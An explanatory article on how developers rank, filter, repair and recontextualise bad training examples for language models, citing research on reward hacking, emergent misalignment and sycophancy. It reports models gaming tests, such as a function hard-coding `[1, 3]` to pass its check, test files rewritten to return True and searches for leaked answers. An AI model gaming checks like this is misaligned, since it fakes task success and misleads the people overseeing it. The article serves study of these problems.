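# Refining Training Data: Ranking, Criticising and Recontextualising Bad Examples

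## What can be done with a bad training example

Refining training data means dealing with examples that developers don't want a language model to imitate. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, and it gets nearly all its abilities from examples, which are either passages of text or prompts with responses. Developers gather these in enormous numbers from web pages, human writers and other models, and some are false, harmful or badly behaved. The obvious remedy is to delete the bad ones, but developers can also rank several responses and keep the best, repair a faulty response, tag it as bad, rewrite it as a warning, or leave it word for word and change the prompt in front of it. Which option makes sense depends on what is wrong with the example, and partly on the stage of training where it appears.

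### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model practises next-token prediction on a large part of the public web, along with books, papers and code. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. That is too much text for people to read, so bad passages at this stage have to be handled by a rule or a classifier that takes little compute.

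Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts with responses. If $D$ is the set of examples (or rows), $x$ a prompt, $y$ its response and $\pi_\theta$ the model's probability for a token, training makes this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In words, the model should give high probability to each token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. The model is usually conditioned on the prompt but not trained to write it. A developer can intervene in three parts of the formula: the set of rows $D$, the response $y$, or the context $x$.

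Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and one "rejected", and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the other. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For coding tasks, the score is often just whether the tests pass.

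Distillation trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes two forms. The student can match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token, or it can train on text the teacher wrote, which amounts to SFT.

An example is on-policy if the current version of the model in training wrote it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, a teacher or an earlier version of the same model. (Song and Zheng reserve "offline" for learning from a fixed collection.) *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two in experiments where the conditions differ only in which model generated the training text. The distinction matters because even a good example can be a poor fit for the model learning from it. A model in use continues from its own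 earlier tokens, including its mistakes, and a teacher's flawless proof doesn't show it what to do after a wrong third step. Song and Zheng cite an old result from imitation learning that a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states can, in the worst case, grow into a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

### Four ways to be bad

An example can be false, or so poor that there is nothing to learn from it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced such examples on purpose. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, like telling someone never to see a doctor. The question in such an example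 is fine, so anyone who knows the right answer can correct the example by replacing the wrong one. If nobody knows it, the example can be removed.

Correcting errors doesn't make dangerous knowledge safe, because text such as working instructions for malware may already be accurate and well written. Developers either delete such text or rewrite it, depending on whether the danger lies in the facts or in how the text presents them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, object to pure deletion because it throws away valuable information along with the harm. In one of their examples, they turn a web page about a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation where a parent explains the picture to a child. That is a sensible way to treat history, but it would be a mistake for malware instructions, because a rewrite that faithfully preserved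 their content would still be dangerous.

Some bad examples show unwanted behaviour, which can be hard to spot because every sentence in them may be true. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 1,000 rows in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user is always right, and the response praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the steps correctly. The set still teaches the model to agree with users, including users who are wrong at test time. Deleting rows does not help, because the fault is in the set as a whole and not in any single row. Adding rows where the user is wrong and the response corrects them does address it.

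Finally, the text can be fine but the label wrong, as when a good response is marked "rejected" or a harmless page gets a high harm score. The remedy is to correct the label and keep the text, but someone has to notice the error first, and labels often come from a shortcut that nobody checks row by row. Olmo 3's preference data contains 125,000 pairs in which a larger model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen response and a much smaller one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected response. The labels in those pairs record which model wrote the response, which usually tracks quality, but training also rewards anything else that distinguishes the larger model's responses. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and those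 authorship-labelled pairs raised the rate more than pairs ranked by a GPT judge did. This shows that labels can be right about quality on average and still teach unwanted behaviour, though it doesn't measure mislabelling itself.

### A row that passes its test

The worked example is a coding row. Wichers and colleagues took a public collection of small Python exercises, where each prompt describes a problem and shows one test that the solution should pass. They wrote a script that finds the value the test checks for, and made each response a function that returns exactly that value. One exercise asks for the first element of each sublist. Its test passes in one sublist holding 1 and 2 and another holding only 3, and the right result is `[1, 3]`. The hacked answer is:

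```python
def Extract(lst):
    return [1, 3]
```

(Strictly speaking, the paper prints this function as the output of a model after training on such rows. The training row it prints is a smallest-prime-divisor function that returns 2 whatever the input. The pattern is the same, and for `Extract` the paper also prints a correct version, which makes it the better specimen. It stands in for a training row from here on.)

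This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task, as when a useless function passes its test. Researchers define it differently. Wichers and colleagues judge by the outcome, counting a solution as a hack when it passes the visible test but fails others. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) judges by the act, so editing a test file counts as a hack even if the submitted code is correct, while merely reading the tests does not. A filter based on one definition will therefore keep some rows that a filter based on the other removes.

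The behaviour also occurs outside toy exercises. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models repository tasks in an environment that had no answer to leak. Nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems, by looking through the repository's history for the fix or through the file system for a newer copy of the source. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in RL environments where the answer did leak. If so, the bad training examples were the models' own attempts, which were rewarded for passing the tests.

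A row like `Extract` matters more because its effects can spread beyond Python exercises. Emergent misalignment (EM) is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives a clear example. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, then asked it for ten ideas for getting money quickly. The original model's list started with freelance work, while the fine-tuned model's list started with "Rob a bank" and went on to Ponzi schemes and counterfeiting.

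In experiments by Wang and colleagues, subtly wrong advice produced slightly more emergent misalignment (EM) than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for anyone relying on a filter to catch the worst rows. The gap may partly be an artefact, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent. Harmless training rows can also cause EM. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, produced it with rows that express odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

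It is less clear how far this carries over to reward hacking in real training. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies reuse one small set of questions, and that the measured rates of EM shift with the questions, the judge and the threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect can be induced but is brittle. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to cure the model almost at once, but most of the cure disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses. EM is a good reason to worry about narrow bad data, but a weak basis for predicting how much harm a particular batch will do.

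### The same row under each operation

**Deleting the example** removes its row and leaves every other row unchanged, so only the set $D$ changes. Bad rows can be hard to recognise. A filter that runs the visible test will keep `Extract`, because it passes. Wichers and colleagues evaluate their trained models with two further tests that the model never sees. A filter could do the same, and `Extract` would fail because it still returns `[1, 3]` on sublists that begin with 5 and 7. Deletion also discards whatever the rows can teach about Python syntax or following instructions. In the main experiment by Wichers and colleagues, every row is a hack, so a perfect filter would return an empty training set.

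**Rank it below a better one.** Suppose the developer draws several responses to the same prompt and one of them is correct:

```python
def Extract(lst):
    return [item[0] for item in lst]
```

With best-of-n, the developer trains on the response that the judge ranks highest, so another sample replaces the hack. With preference training, the hack stays in the data as the rejected half of a pair, and the model learns to move away from it. Both methods change the set of rows without editing any response. Ranking requires at least one good sample among the $n$ and a judge that can distinguish it from the hack. A judge that has only the visible test will rate the two equally.

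**Criticise and rewrite it.** A person or model first writes down the fault (the function ignores its argument and returns a constant) and then revises the response to remove it. Only the response changes, while the prompt and the number of rows stay the same. For this exercise, the revised row may be identical to the best-of-n row, but revision can work even when none of the samples is correct, as long as the reviser can produce a correct answer. If the reviser is a different model from the one being trained, the revised row is also off-policy.

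**Tag it as bad.** The developer keeps the prompt and response and adds a marker that flags the code as a hack. Maini and colleagues do this with harmful web passages during pretraining, then steer generation away from text that makes the marker likely. The marker changes the context around the response, but the model still learns to produce the constant-returning function along with the marker.

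**Ask for it.** The last operation leaves the response unchanged and rewrites the prompt to request the bad behaviour. The developer adds the instruction "Your code should only work on the provided test case", along with a request that the code fail on every other input. The response `return [1, 3]` now does what the prompt asks. In the notation above, the row $(x, y)$ becomes $(x', y)$. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model goes into use. Wichers and colleagues explain that a model that already hacks when told to has little left to learn about hacking from the row, so training puts little pressure on it to hack in general. They found that the method reduced hacking under ordinary prompts, though *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that misbehaviour can return under prompts that resemble the training ones.

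For `Extract` on its own, repair is clearly the best choice, because the right answer is one line long and two more tests will confirm it. Changing the prompt makes more sense as tasks get harder and nobody can easily write the correct response or tell a hack from a solution. The developer then only has to describe the bad behaviour, not judge individual rows. But someone has to know about the behaviour in advance, so the method doesn't work for behaviours nobody anticipated.

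### Two meanings of "recontextualise"

The literature uses "recontextualisation" for two operations that have little in common. In the "synthetic recontextualization" of Maini and colleagues, a language model (Llama-3.1-8B) rewrites a harmful passage into one that explains the harm. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) change the prompt instead. They generate responses with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on those responses with a prompt that permits it. Wichers and colleagues cite this work as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of their own.

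"Text reframing" is a clearer name for the rewriting. Applied to the coding row, it would produce something like a textbook paragraph that shows a function returning a constant, notes that the test passes, and explains why the function is still wrong. Critique and revision would instead leave a working `Extract` and no discussion of the faulty one. "Prompt reframing" covers any change to the prompt that leaves the response unchanged. One variety, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour. Another gives the request an innocent reason, as in a dataset where users say they need insecure code for teaching. "Recontextualization" can then keep the narrow sense that Azarbal and colleagues gave it.

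Text reframing does not train the model to produce the original passage, whereas prompt reframing does train it to produce the original response, token by token, in the hope that it will associate that response with the prompt that requested it.

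## Ranking examples and keeping the best

Deleting rows and ranking them are both forms of selection: a judge scores responses that already exist, and the developer trains on some of them and not on the rest. One formula covers most versions. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the data (a website, a teacher model, or the model in training) produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $a(x,y)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that the selection step accepts that response. The responses that remain follow the distribution

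$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

$Z(x)$ is the share of responses to $x$ that survive, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Each response's share is multiplied by $a/Z$, so responses with above-average acceptance become more common and the others become rarer. But $q$ is zero wherever $p$ is zero, so selection can't create new responses. For example, ranking can't produce a correct `Extract` if the model never writes one.

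Statisticians call this rejection sampling. In the textbook version, which *SEVerA* (2026) summarises, the target distribution is hard to sample from, so statisticians draw from an easier "proposal" distribution and accept only draws that fall within the target. People who train language models use the term more loosely. They rarely write down a target, and instead define it implicitly by discarding examples that fail a test.

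Selection also changes the mix of prompts. A prompt with $Z=0.9$ contributes nine times as many rows as a prompt with $Z=0.1$, so the selected data over-represents easy prompts unless the developer limits the rows per prompt.

### Thresholds

The simplest rule is to keep every row whose score clears a threshold. Suppose a set has 1,000 rows, of which 100 are bad, and a filter removes 80 of the bad rows and 45 good ones. That leaves 875 rows, of which 20 are bad. In the notation above, the average acceptance is 0.2 for bad rows and 0.95 for good ones, and $Z$ is 0.875. The filter cuts the bad share from 10% to 2.3% and loses only one good row in twenty, but more than a third of the rows it removes are good.

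A second, similar filter will probably miss many of the 20 bad rows that survived the first, because they are the ones the first filter couldn't recognise. In the same way, the hacked `Extract` passes its visible test however often the developer reruns it. If the second filter had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, only 4 bad rows would remain among about 816, or 0.5%, but the actual number will probably be higher.

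Raising the threshold too far can make the trained model worse. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, filtered web text at different strengths with a simple quality classifier and trained a GPT-like model on each version. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first, then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao held the amount of remaining data constant, so a shortage of text can't explain the fall. He attributes it to strict filters optimising for the classifier's objective, which differs from actual text quality.

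A strict filter leaves less text to train on, and with enough computing power that can matter more than quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter required at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" and kept 50.4% of the tokens, while the strictest kept 2.1%. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text when given enough passes over the data. Large models also benefited from extra documents with the words in random order.

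Mohri and colleagues, however, measured how well models predict ordinary text, not how they behave. Their result is a good argument against strict quality thresholds when text is scarce, but it has little bearing on a filter that removes hacked code. A model can get better at predicting code while learning to cheat.

### Best-of-n

A threshold may keep all the responses to a prompt or none of them, while best-of-n always keeps exactly one, the highest-scoring of $n$ draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. Let $F(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a fresh response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y\mid x)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then

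$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y\mid x)^n-F^-(y\mid x)^n$$

The first term is the chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$. The second removes the cases where all of them score lower, since $y$ was never drawn in those cases. When each response is rare, the expression is close to $n\,p\,F^{n-1}$. This is the reweighting formula with $a=F^{n-1}$ (the chance that none of the other $n-1$ draws scores higher) and $Z=1/n$. So no response can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was, which limits how often best-of-n can find a rare exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the more general point that how often best-of-n finds an exploit depends on how often the original model produces it and on the number of draws.

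If 20% of a model's responses are good, the chance that eight independent samples include at least one good response is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. In the other 17% of cases, best-of-n, which keeps the top-ranked sample, still keeps a response, and even a perfect judge can only pick the least bad of the eight. A sensible developer therefore also rejects any chosen response that falls below a quality threshold. The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same 20% success rate. If the model always succeeds on a fifth of the prompts and never succeeds on the rest, eight samples are no better than one.

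Developers also want to know how far selection moves the model's behaviour from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over responses from the new distribution. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,p\right)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

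At $n=16$ the bound is about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had quoted it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the judge prefers. Best-of-n can at most make that output certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each possible response is so improbable that the $n$ samples are unlikely to include the same one twice.

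The table applies this to the example where 20% of samples are good. The last column assumes a judge that gives all good responses one score and all bad responses a lower one, with ties broken at random.

| Draws ($n$) | Chance of at least one good response | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Actual divergence with pass/fail scores (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.20 | 0.92 |
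| 16 | 97% | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 3.17 | 1.61 |

Past 16 draws there is almost nothing left to gain in this example, and the true divergence levels off at $\log 5$.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples responses, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Three older methods established this approach. In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, trains on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeats the cycle. When the model fails, it gets the answer as a hint and tries again. The hint changes $p$ rather than $a$, so STaR can reach responses that selection alone could not. RAFT (2023) ranks samples with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response, and trains on the top ones. ReST (2023) generates a large batch and trains on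 it several times, raising the threshold for keeping a response each time. All three can repeat the process with the newly trained model, and errors may build up over the rounds.

The method is still in everyday use, mostly with a stronger model generating the examples. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three coding harnesses (programs that let a model run commands and edit files) and kept only the attempts that passed every unit test. This left 13,078 to 14,159 attempts per harness, about a quarter of the number of tasks, as training data for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

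*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a round of selection between two stages of RL. The model from the first stage generated four candidate chains of reasoning per query, and filtering left about a million examples. The developers then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples before the second stage. One of their filters favoured queries where the remaining candidates agreed on the final answer. This check is easy to run when the right answer is unknown, but it won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

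Selection can make a large difference even on a small dataset. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 self-generated rows selected by rejection sampling and, separately, on the same number of unselected self-generated rows. The average benchmark score was 0.421 with selection and 0.205 without, and the unselected rows made the model worse than before fine-tuning.

Discarding a whole attempt is wasteful when only a few of its dozens of steps are wrong. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) keep failed attempts and use a language model to mark the bad steps. Those steps stay in the context, but the SFT loss excludes their tokens, so the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, discarding failed attempts raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4%, while excluding only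 the bad steps from the loss raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

### Keeping the loser

Best-of-n discards $n-1$ responses per prompt, some of which are informative because they are bad. Preference training keeps a worse response as a negative example. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common method is to sample several responses from one model and have a person or a model pick a preferred and a dispreferred one.

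DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs directly. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, it minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises departures from the frozen copy. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as this measure rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

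The DPO loss depends only on how much training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the chosen response becomes *half* as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, but then the lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody ranked. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid the rejected response without teaching it to give the chosen one. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raises their probability but gives no direct signal against the rejected ones.

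### How clean is clean enough

Whether 2.3% bad rows is acceptable depends on how later training changes their effect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Countdown number game, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a problem file and a test file and can edit both, so it can either solve the problem or rewrite the test to always return "True". The arithmetic is easy to check separately, so the researchers know exactly which passing answers are hacks.

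The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated, unprompted, when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned a range of small open models on this set and then ran RL on new problems, with a passing test as the main reward. The models almost never hacked at the start of RL, so an inspection between the two stages would have found little wrong. The susceptible models then learned the exploit quickly, many within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in more than 96% of final test cases, though neither had learned to hack from RL without the fine-tuning stage.

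This doesn't make 1% a universal limit, because Llama3.1-8B hardly ever hacked after the same training and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In sets of exactly 2,000 rows, hacking set in more slowly with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20% in all three models tested, although one of them still reached a hacking rate of about 80%. Hacking also spread beyond the number game. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, the share of hacks among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The models copied values from the visible tests into their code, the same trick as `return [1, 3]`.

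When the researchers removed every hack before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely hacked during RL and solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This was the best result of any remedy they tried, including inoculation prompting and a penalty for detected hacks. Filtering worked here, though deleting the visible instances of a behaviour doesn't always remove it. It also required an exact check of every row, which few real tasks allow.

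The original filter contributed to the problem by dropping o4-mini's honest failures and keeping the dishonest ones. This made little difference here because nearly every attempt passed, but by the reweighting formula, the effect is larger on harder tasks. If only a quarter of attempts pass, as in *Marathoner*, then $Z=0.25$, and a hack that always passes is four times as common in the selected data as in the raw data.

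### Strong selection with a faulty judge

Most judges are imperfect but harder to fool than an editable test. They are right on average, which is enough for weak selection, but relying on them for strong selection can be disastrous. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that a judge may be accurate on a model's typical responses but inaccurate on the ones that best-of-n picks. Best-of-n picks the responses with the highest scores, and these are more likely to be ones the judge has overrated.

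Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for problems with a definite right answer. Suppose the judge's scores follow a bell curve for correct responses, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and another for wrong responses, with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Best-of-n succeeds when the top correct score beats the top wrong score. For large $n$, the highest of $n$ scores lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so the spread eventually counts for more than the average. If correct responses have the higher mean but wrong ones have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover:

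$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct responses score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for wrong ones. The judge ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 71% of the time, which is respectable, yet $n^\star$ is only $e^2$, or about 7 draws. If the standard deviation for wrong responses were 1.25, $n^\star$ would be about 3,000. A developer who knows only how often the judge ranks pairs correctly can't confidently tell the two cases apart, because that rate barely changes.

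Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, using several highly ranked public reward models. Correct responses had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had the wider spread, so the conditions for a decline in accuracy are common. They also propose a stopping rule that fits two bell curves to the scores, without knowing which responses are correct, and stops drawing responses at the estimated crossover. With the reward model that showed the problem most often, the rule beat plain best-of-n where accuracy declined. It gave no improvement elsewhere.

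The same rise and fall appears when quality is a matter of degree. The classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimised against weaker proxy judges. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold score rises with the square root of the KL divergence $K$ from the original model, then declines. This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy judge's score keeps improving while real quality gets worse.

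Aouad and colleagues also account for how much data the judge was trained on. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. The formula closely fitted their tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxy judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-n has a divergence of at most about $\log n$, so the useful number of draws can grow at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The returns from more data are also small, since doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 3%. The gold score still comes from a model, so neither experiment shows where human satisfaction would peak.

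### "Ranked higher" and "good"

An accurate ranking can still put a bad response first. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, audited two public preference sets that researchers often use for safety training, using GPT-4o-mini to label every response as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the *chosen* responses were unsafe. In the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF that they examined, 87.2% of the *rejected* responses were safe.

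The labels often don't mean what a safety trainer would assume. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of the two responses, but both may be harmful. In one example, a user asks how to hide a license plate to take free gas, and the chosen response gives advice on hiding it. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful. When a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, the rejected response is the refusal.

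Kumar and colleagues kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%). The discarded pairs aren't all errors. Two safe responses can still teach helpfulness, and two unsafe ones can teach a model which is worse. The harm from unsafe chosen responses depends on the training method. Fine-tuning on them would directly teach a model to write unsafe text, while DPO would only push it from the worse response towards the less bad one. The main experiments all use the cleaned pairs, so they don't measure how much harm the raw labels do.

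The judge used to clean the set also makes mistakes. Two of the authors labelled 200 model responses by hand, half of which GPT-4o-mini had called safe and half unsafe. They agreed with it on 93%, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were unsafe responses among the 100 it had called safe. These responses came from safety benchmarks rather than the preference data, so the error rate in the cleaned set may be quite different. When both responses to a prompt are unsafe, the filter can only drop the pair, which leaves the model with no example of a good answer to that request.

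## Criticising and repairing examples

Unlike ranking, repair can produce a good example even when every sampled response is bad. But the new response may also be wrong, and a careless reviser can spoil an example that was fine. Repair is therefore worthwhile only if revisions usually succeed and someone catches the ones that don't.

### Critique, revision and verification

A critique states what is wrong with a response, a revision rewrites the response to remove the fault, and verification decides whether the new version goes into the training set. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, with $C$ for the critic, $R$ for the reviser and $V$ for the verifier:

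$$c\sim C(\cdot\mid x,y),\qquad y'\sim R(\cdot\mid x,y,c),\qquad V(x,y')\in\{\text{accept},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The reviser uses the critique to decide what to change. For the hacked `Extract`, "the function ignores its argument" is a useful critique, while "the code could be cleaner" would only lead to a tidier hack. Revision is the only step that writes a new response, so any repairs or new errors are introduced there. Verification selects among the revised responses, so the earlier reweighting formula still holds with these in place of the original samples.

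Suppose the critic objects to the constant in `Extract`, and the reviser comes back with this:

```python
def Extract(lst):
    return [x for sub in lst for x in sub if x != 2]
```

The function now uses its argument and returns `[1, 3]` on the visible test, but it is still wrong because it only drops every 2. A critic looking for constants would approve it, but running it on a few new lists would expose the error. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) argues more generally that many defects are invisible to the process that created them and appear only when the system observes the result by an independent route.

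*WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline that builds question-answering tests for businesses, follows this principle. A language model writes each item, then criticises it against a rubric using a separate prompt and, where possible, a separate call. A deterministic program decides whether the item passes. If it fails, the model revises it using the critique, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Such a loop can help weak models a lot. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) measured this on clinical notes for 250 patient encounters. Without revision, 26.8% of a small model's notes and 74.8% of a frontier model's passed the acceptance check. With up to five rounds of revision for the small model and three for the frontier model, the rates rose to 83.2% and 98.4%. Critical hallucinations fell from 26 to 6, but the structure of the notes didn't improve. Revising until the check passes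 will always inflate the pass rate, so the paper also compares the notes with reference notes that none of the loop's evaluators use.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known use of critique and revision on training data is the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests without people having to write or label the refusals. The procedure went like this:

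1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to be harmless, answered a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app.
2. The researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked the same model to say how its answer was harmful or unethical in the light of that principle.
3. They asked the model to rewrite the answer to remove the harm.
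4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 on the revised answer with a newly drawn principle, for four revisions in all.
5. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts so that it would stay useful.

The set contained about 183,000 harmful prompts, of which people had written about 42,000 and a model the rest. (A second stage then used reinforcement learning, with a model choosing between pairs of responses.)

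A preference model trained on human judgements scored the answers as more harmless after each revision, with the largest gain after the first. Helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers still improved. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well, apparently because an instruction to make the answer less harmful was enough.

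This stage has critique and revision but no verification, so failed revisions go into the training set. That is tolerable when the usual failure is an answer that is slightly too harmful or preachy, but it would be a poor way to build a set of mathematical proofs.

### Whether models find their own errors

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) applied the same idea more widely. A model answers, writes feedback on its answer and revises it, with no further training. This improved results on many tasks, especially those where quality is a matter of taste. Harm is usually visible in an answer's text, but a wrong step in a calculation can look correct.

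Reasoning turned out to be harder to correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its answers to grade-school mathematics problems and correct them where necessary. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had relied on outside feedback, using the known right answer to decide when to stop revising. Tyen and colleagues found in the same year that models were bad at the critique step, locating the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could often fix the mistake once someone told them where it was.

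Training has since made models better at correcting their own answers. In 2024 Google DeepMind published SCoRe, which uses RL to reward a model for improving on its first attempt. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 11.2 percentage points between its first and second attempts. Afterwards, it rose by 4.4 points. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and later reasoning models often stop partway through an answer, recheck a step and try a different approach. This behaviour became more common during RL on problems with checkable answers.

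Some models can now correct their own reasoning, but they learned to do so from outside feedback during training, in fields where a program could check whether an answer was right. It is less clear how well the skill carries over to faults that no program can score, such as a flattering tone or a misleading omission, which are the faults a developer most wants a critic to find.

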